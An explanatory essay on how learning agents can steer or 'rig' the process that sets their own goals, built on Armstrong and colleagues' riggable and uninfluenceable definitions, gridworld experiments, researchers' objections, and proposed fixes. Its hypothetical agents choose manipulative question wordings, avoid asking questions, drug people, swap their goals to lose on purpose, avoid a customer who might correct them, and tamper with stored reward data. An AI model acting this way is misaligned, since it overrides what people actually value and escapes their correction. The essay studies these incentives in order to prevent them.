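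Armstrong and colleagues observed agents both avoiding questions and giving up reward to ask them in a small simulated world based on their example of the child choosing a career. The agent gets 10 points for reaching some money if it is meant to be a banker, or 1 point for reaching a stethoscope if it is meant to be a doctor, and loses 0.1 points for each step. When both parents would have said "doctor", the trained agent learned to ask neither and went straight to the money. By its own calculation, this earned 4.9 points, because it still gave the banker's reward function a weight of one half. Under the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have confirmed, it scored −0.1, whereas going to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

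When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 points. Going directly to the money would have scored 9.9 under the banker's reward function and wasted fewer steps under the doctor's. The agent took the detour because only the mother's actual answer would give the banker's reward function its full weight. This world has 12 locations and was built to contain the incentive, so we can't use it to estimate how often larger systems behave this way. It does show that Q-learning, a standard training method, can find these strategies by trial and error.

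### The size of the scores is also a choice

The assistant leans towards A because of the 10 and the 1, and neither number comes from Nora's behaviour. Rescaling a single reward function is harmless, but when an agent averages several reward functions, their relative scales affect the result.

Suppose the designer multiplies every score under B by 20, so that a good plan for B scores 20. The evening question is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, and the morning question is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17. The assistant would now give up as many as 6 points to ask the morning question, which it used to avoid, although nothing about Nora has changed. Armstrong's results about cakes and deaths depend on a similar choice, to give one death the same weight as one cake.

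The designer might instead set the best achievable score under each attribution to 10. Both questions are then worth 10 and silence is worth 5, so the assistant asks and has no reason to prefer either wording. This works as long as those scores stay equal. If the shop runs out of vegetables and the best plan for B drops to 6, the evening question is worth 9.6 and the morning question 7.2, so the assistant again has an incentive to prefer the evening question.

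The relative size of the scores also matters for an assistant that has a fixed prior and is scored on what Nora actually values. With the original scores of 10 and 1, it should plan for A whenever it gives A a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. Its beliefs would be sound even if it bought crisps on such weak evidence, and any fault would lie in the scores, though someone watching might suspect a self-serving reading.

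A designer who can calculate the best policy can tell the two kinds of assistant apart by adding a large constant to one candidate reward function and checking whether the best policy changes. Suppose the designer adds 100 points to every outcome under B. If the weights are fixed at 50:50, every policy gains 50 points, so the best policy stays the same. If the score depends on what the assistant learns, each policy gains 100 points multiplied by the probability that the assistant ends up learning B. That is 70 points for the morning question and 10 for the evening one, so the assistant switches to the morning question.

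Armstrong and colleagues prove a more general result about relabelling, which means replacing the candidate reward functions in a way that preserves weighted averages between them. They call a learning process riggable if its expected result depends on the agent's policy. They show that a process is riggable exactly when, under some relabelling, the best policy at some point accepts an outcome that is certain to be worse by every candidate reward function. In their example with the two parents, if asking the mother takes away a point under both reward functions, the agent still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it gets by asking the father. So if a process is riggable, harmless scores in today's design are weak reassurance, because a later change to the scores could make the agent behave badly by every standard it might learn.

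### The objection that updating a fixed prior cannot be rigged

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a properly built agent would have no such incentive. In 2020, in the comments on Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, he compared two designs. In the first, an "estimator" updates its probabilities for reward functions by a fixed formula and scores the whole episode at the end, while a separate "actor" with an accurate model of the world tries to maximise that score. Shah agreed that the actor's best policy is to rig the estimator. In the second design, an assistance game, a single agent maximises the reward it expects under its prior. This agent may misunderstand people and so act badly, but it can't expect to gain by steering its own beliefs.

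The reason is a property of Bayesian updating called conservation of expected evidence. If an answer will be either yes or no, then

P(A | yes) P(yes) + P(A | no) P(no) = P(A).

The average of the agent's possible later beliefs equals its present belief. A very likely answer can't raise the probability of A by much, because the agent already expected it.

Suppose Nora's assistant has a model of how each wording affects her. In the evening, she always endorses snacking if she values it, and does so 80% of the time if she values health. In the morning, she endorses it 60% of the time if she values it, and never if she values health. If the two values are equally likely, her overall probabilities of endorsing snacking are the same as before, 0.9 in the evening and 0.3 in the morning. But an evening endorsement now raises the probability of A only from 50% to about 56%.

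| How the assistant is scored | No question | Morning wording | Evening wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward function it learns from her answer | 5 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| By what she in fact values, with a fixed prior | 5 | 5 | 5.1 |

The morning question is useless to the Bayesian assistant, which would buy crisps after either answer, but the assistant has no reason to avoid it. The evening wording occasionally reveals that she values health, and is worth at most 0.1 points to the assistant. Even perfect knowledge of her values would be worth only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. A question worth 9.1 therefore can't get all its value from information, and the rest must come from changing the goal.

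Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020). In the discussion below the post, he agreed that there is no rigging if the prior and the updating concern things that are truly beyond the AI's influence, but argued that many processes only appear to meet this condition. For example, an AI might begin at 50:50 between cake and death and update on whatever the programmer says. The AI can rig this process completely by getting the programmer to say the easier word, even though the process sounds like a prior and an update. It lacks a model of how the programmer's words depend on something the AI can't change.

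He also argued that a fixed reward function can produce the same behaviour as rigging. Suppose a medical AI knows that an operation would help a patient, but may operate only with consent. It will try to persuade the patient to agree. "Operate if the patient consents" may be a legitimate thing to value, even though the AI appears to be steering the patient towards the answer it wants. The formula for V(π) leads to the same difficulty. Its inner sum, Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h), is a single reward function over histories. Armstrong and colleagues note that one can't deduce from this function whether the learning process was riggable, so the designer has to examine the process itself.

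In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI knows that a person would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more after being forced to take some. If the AI assumes that people know their own reward function and communicate it, it must find a reward function that explains both facts. Under one candidate, heroin is bad for this person if the AI asks first and good if the AI forces it on them first. An AI that accepted this candidate might conclude that it should use force. This would involve no conflict or deception between the estimator and the actor.

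Shah answered that this was a problem with the prior and the assumptions about behaviour, and that he had been talking only about rigging. He hadn't claimed that writing down an assistance game makes a system safe. Armstrong added a note to his post saying that he seemed to have misunderstood Shah's point. Shah is right that an optimal agent of the kind he describes doesn't profit from rigging, judged by its own prior, as the second row of the table illustrates. But even when a specification uses the words "prior" and "update", someone has to check that the updates come from a model of facts that the agent can't alter, and check separately whether the model's assumptions about people are any good.

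### Rigging compared with wireheading

Armstrong and colleagues cite an example in which an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password. The post they cite calls rigging a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, as the house robot does when it short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower.

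The two cases are alike because a measurement stops depending on what it was meant to measure. The sensor was supposed to track how well the robot did its work, and the password to show whether the user had permission. Once the agent controls the reading, a high reading is weak evidence of good work or permission.

But an engineer would find these faults in different places. The robot's sensor gives a false reading, so testing the sensor would expose the problem. In the password case, the user typed the right characters and the log correctly records a match, so testing the password check would reveal nothing wrong. The engineer would have to look at the algorithm's earlier messages to the user.

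Nora's assistant is harder to audit than either. In the password case, everyone agrees that the check was meant to establish whether the user knew the password before the conversation began. An engineer who reads the assistant's messages to Nora can see that it chose the evening wording and calculate that this choice was worth 5.4 points to it. But the engineer can't say that her evening answer was the wrong one without a premise about which of her answers counts, and the messages don't provide one.

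## Testing whether the agent's actions can change what it learns

Nora's shopping assistant would give up points to ask its question in the evening, because the wording affects what it comes to believe about her. To rule this out, a designer has to check whether any of the assistant's actions could have such an effect. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties to check for. A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only learns about facts that the agent can't change. It is unriggable if the agent can't shift the result on average.

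### The two definitions

As in the value formula, h is a complete history, π is the agent's policy, ξ is its prior over environments and ρ is the learning process in both definitions. An environment μ fully specifies how the world would respond to whatever the agent did. For example, in one environment Nora values her health but accepts any treat someone offers her in the evening.

When a process is uninfluenceable, the environment already determines which reward function is right, or at least how probable each one is. Let η be a rule that gives these probabilities for each environment. The process ρ is uninfluenceable if there is some η for which

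P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

for every reward function R and every complete history h. The agent's actions affect the right-hand side only by helping it to work out which environment it is in.

The definition of unriggable concerns averages. At the end of a history, the process may still give weight to several reward functions, and their weighted average is itself a reward function:

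e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R.

Let g be any point that the agent might have reached partway through a history. The process is unriggable if, for every g, the expected result

Σ_h P(h | g, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise the process is riggable. With only two candidate reward functions, this means that no policy can make either one more probable on average. The definition is slightly more permissive when there are three or more. An agent might be able to exchange a moderate reward function for an even chance of two extreme ones that average out to it, and the process would still count as unriggable.

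Nora's assistant fails this test because it ends up with A 90% of the time with the evening wording and 30% of the time with the morning wording. The Bayesian assistant with a fixed prior passes because its belief in A stays at 50% on average, whichever question it asks.

Conservation of expected evidence is also why every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever the agent does next, its average later belief in each environment equals its present one:

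Σ_h P(h | g, π, ξ) P(μ | h, ξ) = P(μ | g, ξ).

In an uninfluenceable process, beliefs about reward functions come from applying η to beliefs about environments, and the agent can't change η. The expected result therefore depends on what the agent knows at g, not on π. An agent that asks many questions may end up more certain than one that asks none, but it can't expect its questions to favour A.

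### A child with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues apply both definitions to the child who lets whichever parent they ask first choose between banking and medicine. The same learning process can pass both tests, only one, or neither, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's beliefs | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Uninfluenceable | Unriggable |
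|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Their answers are independent, and either is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | No | No |

If the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the world that the child doesn't know. The rule η gives the banker's reward function in the world where both parents would say "banker" and the doctor's in the world where both would say "doctor". The child can find out which world it is in by asking either parent.

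If their answers are independent, the child still can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. But no η can reproduce what the child learns. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain of the banker's reward function but can't rule out this world, so η would have to give that reward function probability 1 here. By the same reasoning, asking the father would require η to give the doctor's reward function probability 1 here too, which is impossible. In this world the child's choice of parent decides the career, even though the child can't tell in advance which choice leads where.

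If the child does know both answers in advance, and they differ, the process is riggable. The amount of rigging is easy to calculate here. Asking the mother instead of the father raises the probability of "banker" by

P(mother "banker", father "doctor") − P(mother "doctor", father "banker").

The process is unriggable when these two probabilities are equal, and uninfluenceable when both are zero.

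### What an unriggable process still permits

An agent can completely reverse its goal in each possible outcome without changing the average goal across outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, whose side and reward function depend on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and scores a point if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and scores a point if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. The chance that it will end up wanting white to win is one half whether or not it takes the action, so the process is unriggable.

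The agent should still make the swap, because it will then score by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it would win 30% of its games by trying but could deliberately lose almost all of them, the swap raises its expected score from 0.3 to nearly 1. The swap leaves the average reward function unchanged but pairs each reward function with the side for which it is easier to satisfy.

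An unriggable process can also let the agent learn from the wrong source. In *Reward function learning* (2018), Armstrong imagines a robot that doesn't know whether it should cook or wash. It can ask an adult, who has an opinion, or an infant, who answers at random, and it treats the first answer as final. The process is unriggable because the robot considers both answers equally likely whichever person it asks. This also means the robot has no reason to prefer the adult, so it will ask the infant if the infant is closer.

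Armstrong also points out that this process is unriggable only while the robot doesn't know enough to exploit it. If the robot finds out that the adult wants it to wash, and cooking earns more points, it can ask the infant instead and have an even chance of being allowed to cook.

The same thing happens to the child whose parents answer independently if the child can first overhear the mother telling a friend what she would advise. If she favours banking, the child asks her. If she favours medicine, the child asks the father, who will say "banker" half the time. This raises the chance of becoming a banker from 1/2 to 3/4. If the banker's career is worth 10 points and the doctor's 1, as in the original example, the expected score rises from 5.5 to 7.75, so eavesdropping is worth up to 2.25 points to the child. The process is therefore riggable from the start when the child can eavesdrop.

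Eavesdropping wouldn't help the child if the parents agreed, because hearing the mother's answer would also reveal the father's, leaving nothing to choose between. An uninfluenceable process stays unriggable when the agent gets more information, because both answers depend on the same underlying fact. Without such a fact, a process is unriggable only because certain probabilities happen to match, and almost any true information about one parent would break that match. Unriggability alone therefore gives little reassurance about an assistant that will keep learning about the people it serves.

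### When unriggable amounts to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, their Theorem 4. For any unriggable process ρ, there is an uninfluenceable process ρ′, perhaps with a larger set of environments and a new prior over them, that matches it in two ways:

- The agent expects the same observations after every action.
- Each complete history leads to the same average reward function.

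The condition is that the set of environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments, in which every action has a single fixed result, is always large enough. The value formula uses only the average reward function, so the best policy is the same under ρ and ρ′.

The theorem requires only that the averages match, so it is weaker than it may sound. For the child with independent parents, Armstrong and colleagues construct the following η′, where R_B is the banker's reward function and R_D is the doctor's.

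| What the parents would say | Reward function under η′ | Score if R_B gives 10 and R_D gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1½ R_B − ½ R_D | 14.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 1½ R_D − ½ R_B | −3.5 |
| One of each | ½ R_B + ½ R_D | 5.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average is (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10, as it should be. If she says "doctor", the average is (−3.5 + 5.5)/2 = 1. The child behaves exactly as before. But if both parents recommend medicine, the reward function that η′ calls correct gives negative weight to banking, though neither parent asked for that. The theorem guarantees that some set of fixed facts would justify the agent's behaviour, but not that anyone cares about those facts.

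This also limits what an assessor can learn from records of the agent's conversations. Suppose a grandparent chooses the career in advance by tossing a coin, and whichever parent the child asks reads out the result. The child would hear "banker" half the time from either parent, just as when the parents answer independently, yet only the grandparent's process is uninfluenceable. To tell the two processes apart, an assessor would have to ask both parents on the same occasion or know how they arrive at their answers.

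### What rigging can cost

The child who gave up a point to ask the mother did worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker's reward function | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor's reward function | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Reward function the child ends up with | Banker's | Doctor's |
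| Score the child receives | 9 | 1 |

A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that can either ask a person to try heroin or administer it without asking. If it administers the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward function that gives 5 for administering and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns a reward function that gives −1 for administering and 1 for asking. Asking scores higher under both reward functions, but the agent administers the drug because it receives 5 for doing so and only 1 for asking.

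Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, whereas for a riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions always produces one (their Theorem 7). They prove the second part by finding a point where two actions lead to different average reward functions, then constructing scores that produce the sacrifice. In the example of the child's parents, the banker's reward function could give 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, while the doctor's gives −1 and 0. Asking the mother leads to the banker's reward function and a score of 1, while asking the father leads to the doctor's and a score of 0. The child therefore asks the mother, although both reward functions give one point more for asking the father. The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable system will make such a sacrifice, because a system's actual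 scores may be very different from those in the proof.

An agent may also rig the learning process after it has acted. *Reward function learning* describes a version of the household robot in which two levers set the robot's goal. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then walk to the lever that makes cooking its goal. The only purpose of the walk is to justify the cooking it has already done. Someone who looked only at the robot's final goal would conclude that it had behaved well throughout.

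### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a simulated grid of four squares by three. The agent starts next to the father, with the mother two squares away on the other side. The money is directly above the starting square and the stethoscope directly below it. The agent's state combines its position with one of three beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided), which makes 36 states. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up, with at most ten steps in an episode.

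For comparison, they trained a counterfactual agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They treated her answer as the correct one.

| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
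| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Refusing to ask, in the second row, counts as rigging even though both parents would give the same answer, because not asking leaves the agent at 50:50 and asking either parent does not. An assessor therefore has to check what conclusion a process leads to when the agent does nothing, as well as after each question.

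In the third row the process is unriggable, and the agent asks the father because he is closer, not in order to become a banker. This saves two steps, or 0.2 points. When the parents agree, asking him does no harm, and the agent averages 5.2. When they disagree, it pursues the wrong career by the mother's standard and scores −0.3. Its overall average by her standard is 2.45, which is 2.55 points lower than the counterfactual agent's.

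That loss depends on treating the mother as right. If Armstrong and colleagues had chosen the father, the ordinary agent would have scored perfectly in this row. Although the experiment can't show whose answer should count, it shows that an agent able to influence the learning process can learn from whichever parent's answer is more convenient.

### An uninfluenceable process can still be a bad one

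Passing even the stricter test is little evidence that the agent is learning the right thing. *Reward function learning* gives several bad processes that pass it. A process that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent does will change its conclusion. Processes that always ask the infant, or that find out what the adult wants and adopt the opposite, are also uninfluenceable. The last of these passes because the test excludes reversing a goal during learning, and here the designer reversed it beforehand.

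Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in a comment on *learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the paper. Suppose a reward function counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles, and the agent's actions don't affect the probability that it will adopt this function. The learning process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. Holtman concluded that the mathematical property doesn't match what the word "uninfluenceable" seems to imply, and that a better definition would need to represent the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment.

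Holtman is right about the example, but it doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern only whether an agent can influence the choice of its reward function. In his example, the agent manipulates the person to score well on the goal it already has, without influencing that choice. An assessor who reports that a system is uninfluenceable should therefore say what the agent can't influence, or readers may take the result as a guarantee that it won't manipulate people.

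### Applying the tests to a real system

An assessor can begin by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes how an algorithm that checks passwords became riggable. At first it only checked whether users of a forum had typed the right password. Its designers then let it send one fixed message asking for the password, which was still safe because the message couldn't change whether a user knew the password. It became riggable when they let it send any message, because it could then tell users the password. The assessor therefore has to redraw the diagram whenever the system gains a new ability.

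Tom Everitt and others devised a standard rule for reading such diagrams. In a diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a quantity X only if arrows lead from its decision to X and from X to its score. *MONA* (2025) uses the rule to compare two training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward. The alternative method gives each action only an immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which removes the incentive to control later steps. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action, so an assessor would need to examine closely how the overseer decides.

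The diagram also has to include the hardware and software that supply the reward during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two arrangements. In one, a computer stores people's feedback and passes it to the training procedure. In the other, a program calculates the reward from observations and stores the result. Reinforcement learning theory assumes that whatever supplies the reward lies outside the agent's environment. A system with access to the computer might break that assumption by changing the stored feedback or the program. A diagram that showed only the system's conversations with Nora would omit this possibility.

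If the diagram has no path from the agent's actions to its choice of goal, that is good evidence that the agent can't steer the choice, provided the diagram is complete. The presence of a path is less informative, because the diagram doesn't show whether the effect is large or favours any particular result. Online RLHF, for example, always has such a path, because the system's outputs affect which comparisons people make, and those comparisons train the reward model.

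The update rule needs separate inspection. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argued that almost the whole problem lies in this rule. Even rules that seem careful can go wrong. In *learning and manipulating learning*, he gives the example of an AI that is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies, and it will accept the truthful guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard that is. It is already 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, and the red guard will probably say "cake". If death is easier to supply, the AI does better to stop investigating at 98%, before it has to accept the guard's answer.

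Treating the most likely possibility as certain can have a similar effect. An article on the explanatory website Arbital describes a delivery robot that is 60% confident that a customer wants a parcel at home and 40% confident that it should go to the office. The robot always chooses and judges its plans by its best guess. It would take a longer route to avoid passing the restaurant where the customer is having lunch, because the customer might redirect it. In terms of the definitions, the learning process settles on "home" with certainty if the robot avoids the customer, but only 60% of the time if they meet. If the process kept both possibilities at 60:40 until the customer spoke, the average would be 60:40 on either route.

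### Measuring the size of the effect

For a simple system, an assessor could measure rigging with a randomised trial. The shopping company might assign customers at random to the evening wording, the morning wording or no question, and compare how often the assistant concludes that they value snacking. With 500 customers for each wording, a gap between 90% and 30% would be unmistakable. Detecting a gap of one percentage point near 50% would take more than 20,000 customers for each wording.

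The average over all conversations can hide serious rigging in a few of them. If the assistant can raise the probability of A from 30% to 90% in only 1% of conversations, the overall probability rises by only 0.6 percentage points. This is a practical reason to apply the definition from every point g. The assessor should start some trials in situations where steering looks easy, such as when Nora is tired or has just asked for advice.

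For a chatbot, the assessor could gather comparisons under several different policies, train a reward model on each set, and have all the models score the same answers. The assessor would then compare the differences between answers' scores, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on those differences. Each policy would need several reward models, because two models trained on similar data will differ by chance. Small consistent differences between policies would probably remain even without steering, because training a neural network only approximates Bayesian updating. Armstrong warns that such approximations may be exploitable.

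An assessor also has to decide which probabilities to use. Holtman pointed out that the paper's conditions apply to the agent's prior, not to the actual environment. Suppose the designers give Nora's assistant a model in which wording has no effect on her answers. Under that model the process is uninfluenceable, and an assistant that plans with it has no reason to prefer evenings. But if a developer then trains the assistant on the points it earns, those points will depend on Nora's real answers. Evening questions will earn more, so training will favour them regardless of the model. The assessor should therefore use both the agent's own model and the best available estimate of how people really respond.

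### Where the tests become impractical

Unriggability must hold for every policy, and there are far too many to try. Checking that no single action shifts the expected result at any point is enough, but the number of points grows quickly with the number of steps. A system with two possible actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps has 349,525 points at which it might have to act. A chatbot has far more, because it chooses among all the messages it could write. The assessor could instead train a second system to shift the result as far as possible. If it succeeded, that would be strong evidence that the learning process can be rigged, but if it failed, a more capable system might still find a way.

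Strict unriggability may also be undesirable. Designers usually want to be able to change their minds about a system after they have switched it on, but Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can affect what those people decide. *Reward function learning* makes the same point about human feedback in general. It suggests that we might accept a little rigging in return for other benefits, which would make it important to measure how much rigging occurs.

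An uninfluenceable process faces a deeper difficulty, because the fact it is supposed to learn may not exist yet. In the discussion below that post, Armstrong says that when an AI asks people about their preferences, it learns something about them, they learn something about themselves, and they form preferences they didn't have before. He thinks these effects can't be cleanly separated. If Nora has never considered whether she would give up crisps for a holiday, she has no answer for the assistant to discover, and its question may help create one.

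A designer could make the process uninfluenceable by choosing a fixed fact, such as what Nora would have said last Saturday morning in reply to a particular question. But the choice of morning and question is a normative assumption, and the designer would also have to define "asking" and "Nora" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with "asking a parent".

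There seems to be no published study that applies either definition to a trained language model or to a product in use. Armstrong and colleagues proposed trying the methods on standard benchmark problems and looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify. Without such work, there is no agreed threshold for how much rigging is acceptable. An assessor can still report the largest shift found, the policies that produced it and the number of people who took part. That shift would be a lower bound on how much the system can be rigged, so a small figure might only mean that nobody had tried the right policy.

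## Redesigning the learning process so that steering it gains nothing

Researchers have proposed changing how an assistant learns or how it is scored, so that it gains little or nothing by steering what it learns. A designer who finds that the evening wording shifts what Nora's assistant learns could instead ban that wording, but the assistant would then do best with the next most favourable question, and the designer would have to find and ban that one too.

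### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain counterfactual learning with an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever reward function someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it must instead maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward function itself. A third option is to make its goal whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what people would have written without it.

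The same change works for any learning process ρ. The designer picks a default policy d, which the agent need not follow. In each environment μ, following d would lead to certain histories, and ρ would assign probabilities to reward functions at the end of each one. The new process uses those probabilities:

P(R | η_d, μ) = Σ_h P(h | d, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's own policy π doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the environment alone fixes the result and the process is uninfluenceable.

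Suppose the designer makes the morning wording the default for Nora's assistant. The assistant's goal then depends on how she would have answered the morning question, whichever question it actually asks. As before, she endorses snacking in the morning 60% of the time if she values it and never if she values health, and an evening endorsement makes it about 56% likely that she values snacking. Assuming the two answers are related only through her values, the probability that she would also have endorsed it in the morning is then 0.6 × 0.56, or about one third. She endorses snacking in the evening 90% of the time, and if she doesn't, the probability is zero. The average is therefore 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, the same as if the assistant had asked in the morning.

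The evening question used to be worth 9.1 points to the assistant and is now worth 0.9 × 10/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1. The morning question is still worth 3.7, so the assistant does better by asking the morning question, whose answer counts.

The drawback is that the agent must predict something that never happens. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it can learn to do so if the same process produces people's feedback in the real world and the hypothetical one. The shopping company could also leave a random group of customers without the assistant, though this would show what customers typically say, not what Nora would have said. The prediction gets harder the longer the assistant runs, and after five years of deliveries it is difficult to know what she would have liked without them.

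The designer must also specify what the words of the instruction refer to. "If we had not switched you on" is ambiguous when a company runs thousands of copies of an assistant, because "you" could mean one copy or all of them. If only one copy were left off, the others could still influence Nora.

### Treating answers as evidence about a fixed goal

Direct learning assumes that people have a fixed intended reward function and treats what they say and do as evidence about it. Assistance games work this way, and so does the version of Nora's assistant that has a fixed prior and earns points for what she actually values.

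Causal influence diagrams show what this design removes. They represent a decision problem as a network, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use these diagrams to work out which quantities an agent could have an incentive to observe and which to control.

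When people can update the reward function of an ordinary reinforcement learner, the diagram contains this path:

action → updated reward function → reward.

The agent may therefore gain by influencing the update. In direct learning, the intended reward function takes the place of the updated one. It has an arrow to the reward, but no arrow reaches it from the agent's actions. The agent can still influence the data that people provide, but the data affect the reward only through what the agent does next:

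action → data → later action → reward.

Nora's assistant could still affect her answer, but it would gain only by making the answer more informative about her values.

Everitt and colleagues list three assumptions behind this result. The data must affect the world only through the agent, they must carry no information about how the world works apart from the person's goal, and the reward must not depend on the data. The first assumption could easily fail for Nora. If telling the assistant she wants to stop snacking helps her stop, her answer affects her health directly.

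They illustrate the designs with an agent that moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area, but its initial reward function favours rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent visits, and the agent can also change the rewards for rocks and diamonds by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learner does best by making both valuable and collecting both. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. A counterfactual learner whose default policy is to go to the user and stay there can predict the correction once it has learned how the user behaves, and it also collects diamonds.

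Direct learning depends heavily on the prior and on the assumed link between people's values and their behaviour. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this link from data within the model, and the designer has to supply it. Suppose the designer assumes that Nora's answer matches her values 90% of the time, whatever the wording. An evening endorsement would then raise the probability of A from 50% to 90%, when the correct figure is about 56%.

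Programmers can also implement the design wrongly. An easy mistake is to judge every plan by the agent's current best estimate of the reward function. Such an agent would assign no value to asking a question, because its plans would not account for what it could learn from the answer.

Both direct and counterfactual learning can also give an agent too strong an incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

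### Cancelling the shift with algebra

An appendix by Armstrong and colleagues shows how to make a riggable process unriggable by adjusting the reward functions themselves. The designer again picks a default policy d. Let e(g) be the average reward function that the agent would expect to end up with if it followed d from a point g. If an action a would shift this average, the designer adds a correction to every reward function that the agent might learn afterwards:

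T(g, a) = e(g) − Σ_o P(o | g, a) e(g, a, o),

where o is the next observation. Applying this at each step in turn, from the first to the last, removes every shift in the average.

With the morning wording as the default, Nora's assistant expects 0.3 R_A + 0.7 R_B, where R_A rewards snacks and R_B rewards health. The evening wording would give 0.9 R_A + 0.1 R_B, so the correction is −0.6 R_A + 0.6 R_B. After an evening question, the assistant therefore learns one of two reward functions:

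- 0.4 R_A + 0.6 R_B if she endorses snacking
- 1.6 R_B − 0.6 R_A if she says she wants to stop.

These average out to the 0.3 and 0.7 that the designer wanted. But if Nora says she wants to stop, the assistant now loses points for any pleasure it gives her from snacks, a penalty she never asked for. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce reward functions that are not weighted averages of the original ones.

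The table shows what each question is worth to the assistant under the designs discussed so far. The rows use different goals, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Design | No question | Morning wording | Evening wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original process | 5 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Counterfactual, with the morning wording as default | 3 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Direct learning | 5 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Algebraic correction, with the morning wording as default | 3 | 3.7 | 3.76 |

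The correction cuts the advantage of the evening wording over the morning one from 5.4 points to 0.06. A small advantage remains because the correction fixes only the average, and the assistant can still choose its plan after hearing the answer. The chess player that swaps its goals exploits the same freedom on a larger scale. The method also needs accurate probabilities for what would follow each action, since any error would leave part of the shift in place.

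### Leaving some effects out of the score

A designer may worry about the person as well as the learning process. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples. Their agent gets no credit for benefits its actions produce through the delicate part.

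The designer scores an action a by picking a default action and working out how the delicate part Z would have developed after it. The agent's score is the reward that a would bring if everything else responded to a but Z developed as it would have after the default. Suppose the assistant earns a point for each packet of crisps that Nora keeps, and she keeps half of them. A month of vouchers would raise this to 90%, only by changing her tastes. Under ordinary training, the vouchers would earn the assistant 40 extra points per 100 packets. If the designer treats her tastes as delicate, the vouchers earn it nothing, but it can still earn points by delivering the crisps undamaged.

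Several of the other designs fit this scheme. Farquhar and colleagues interpret counterfactual learning as the case where the delicate part is the reward function. Freezing a model of someone's preferences and scoring the agent by it is the case where Z stays at its present value. However the designer sets Z, its value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive to steer the learning process returns.

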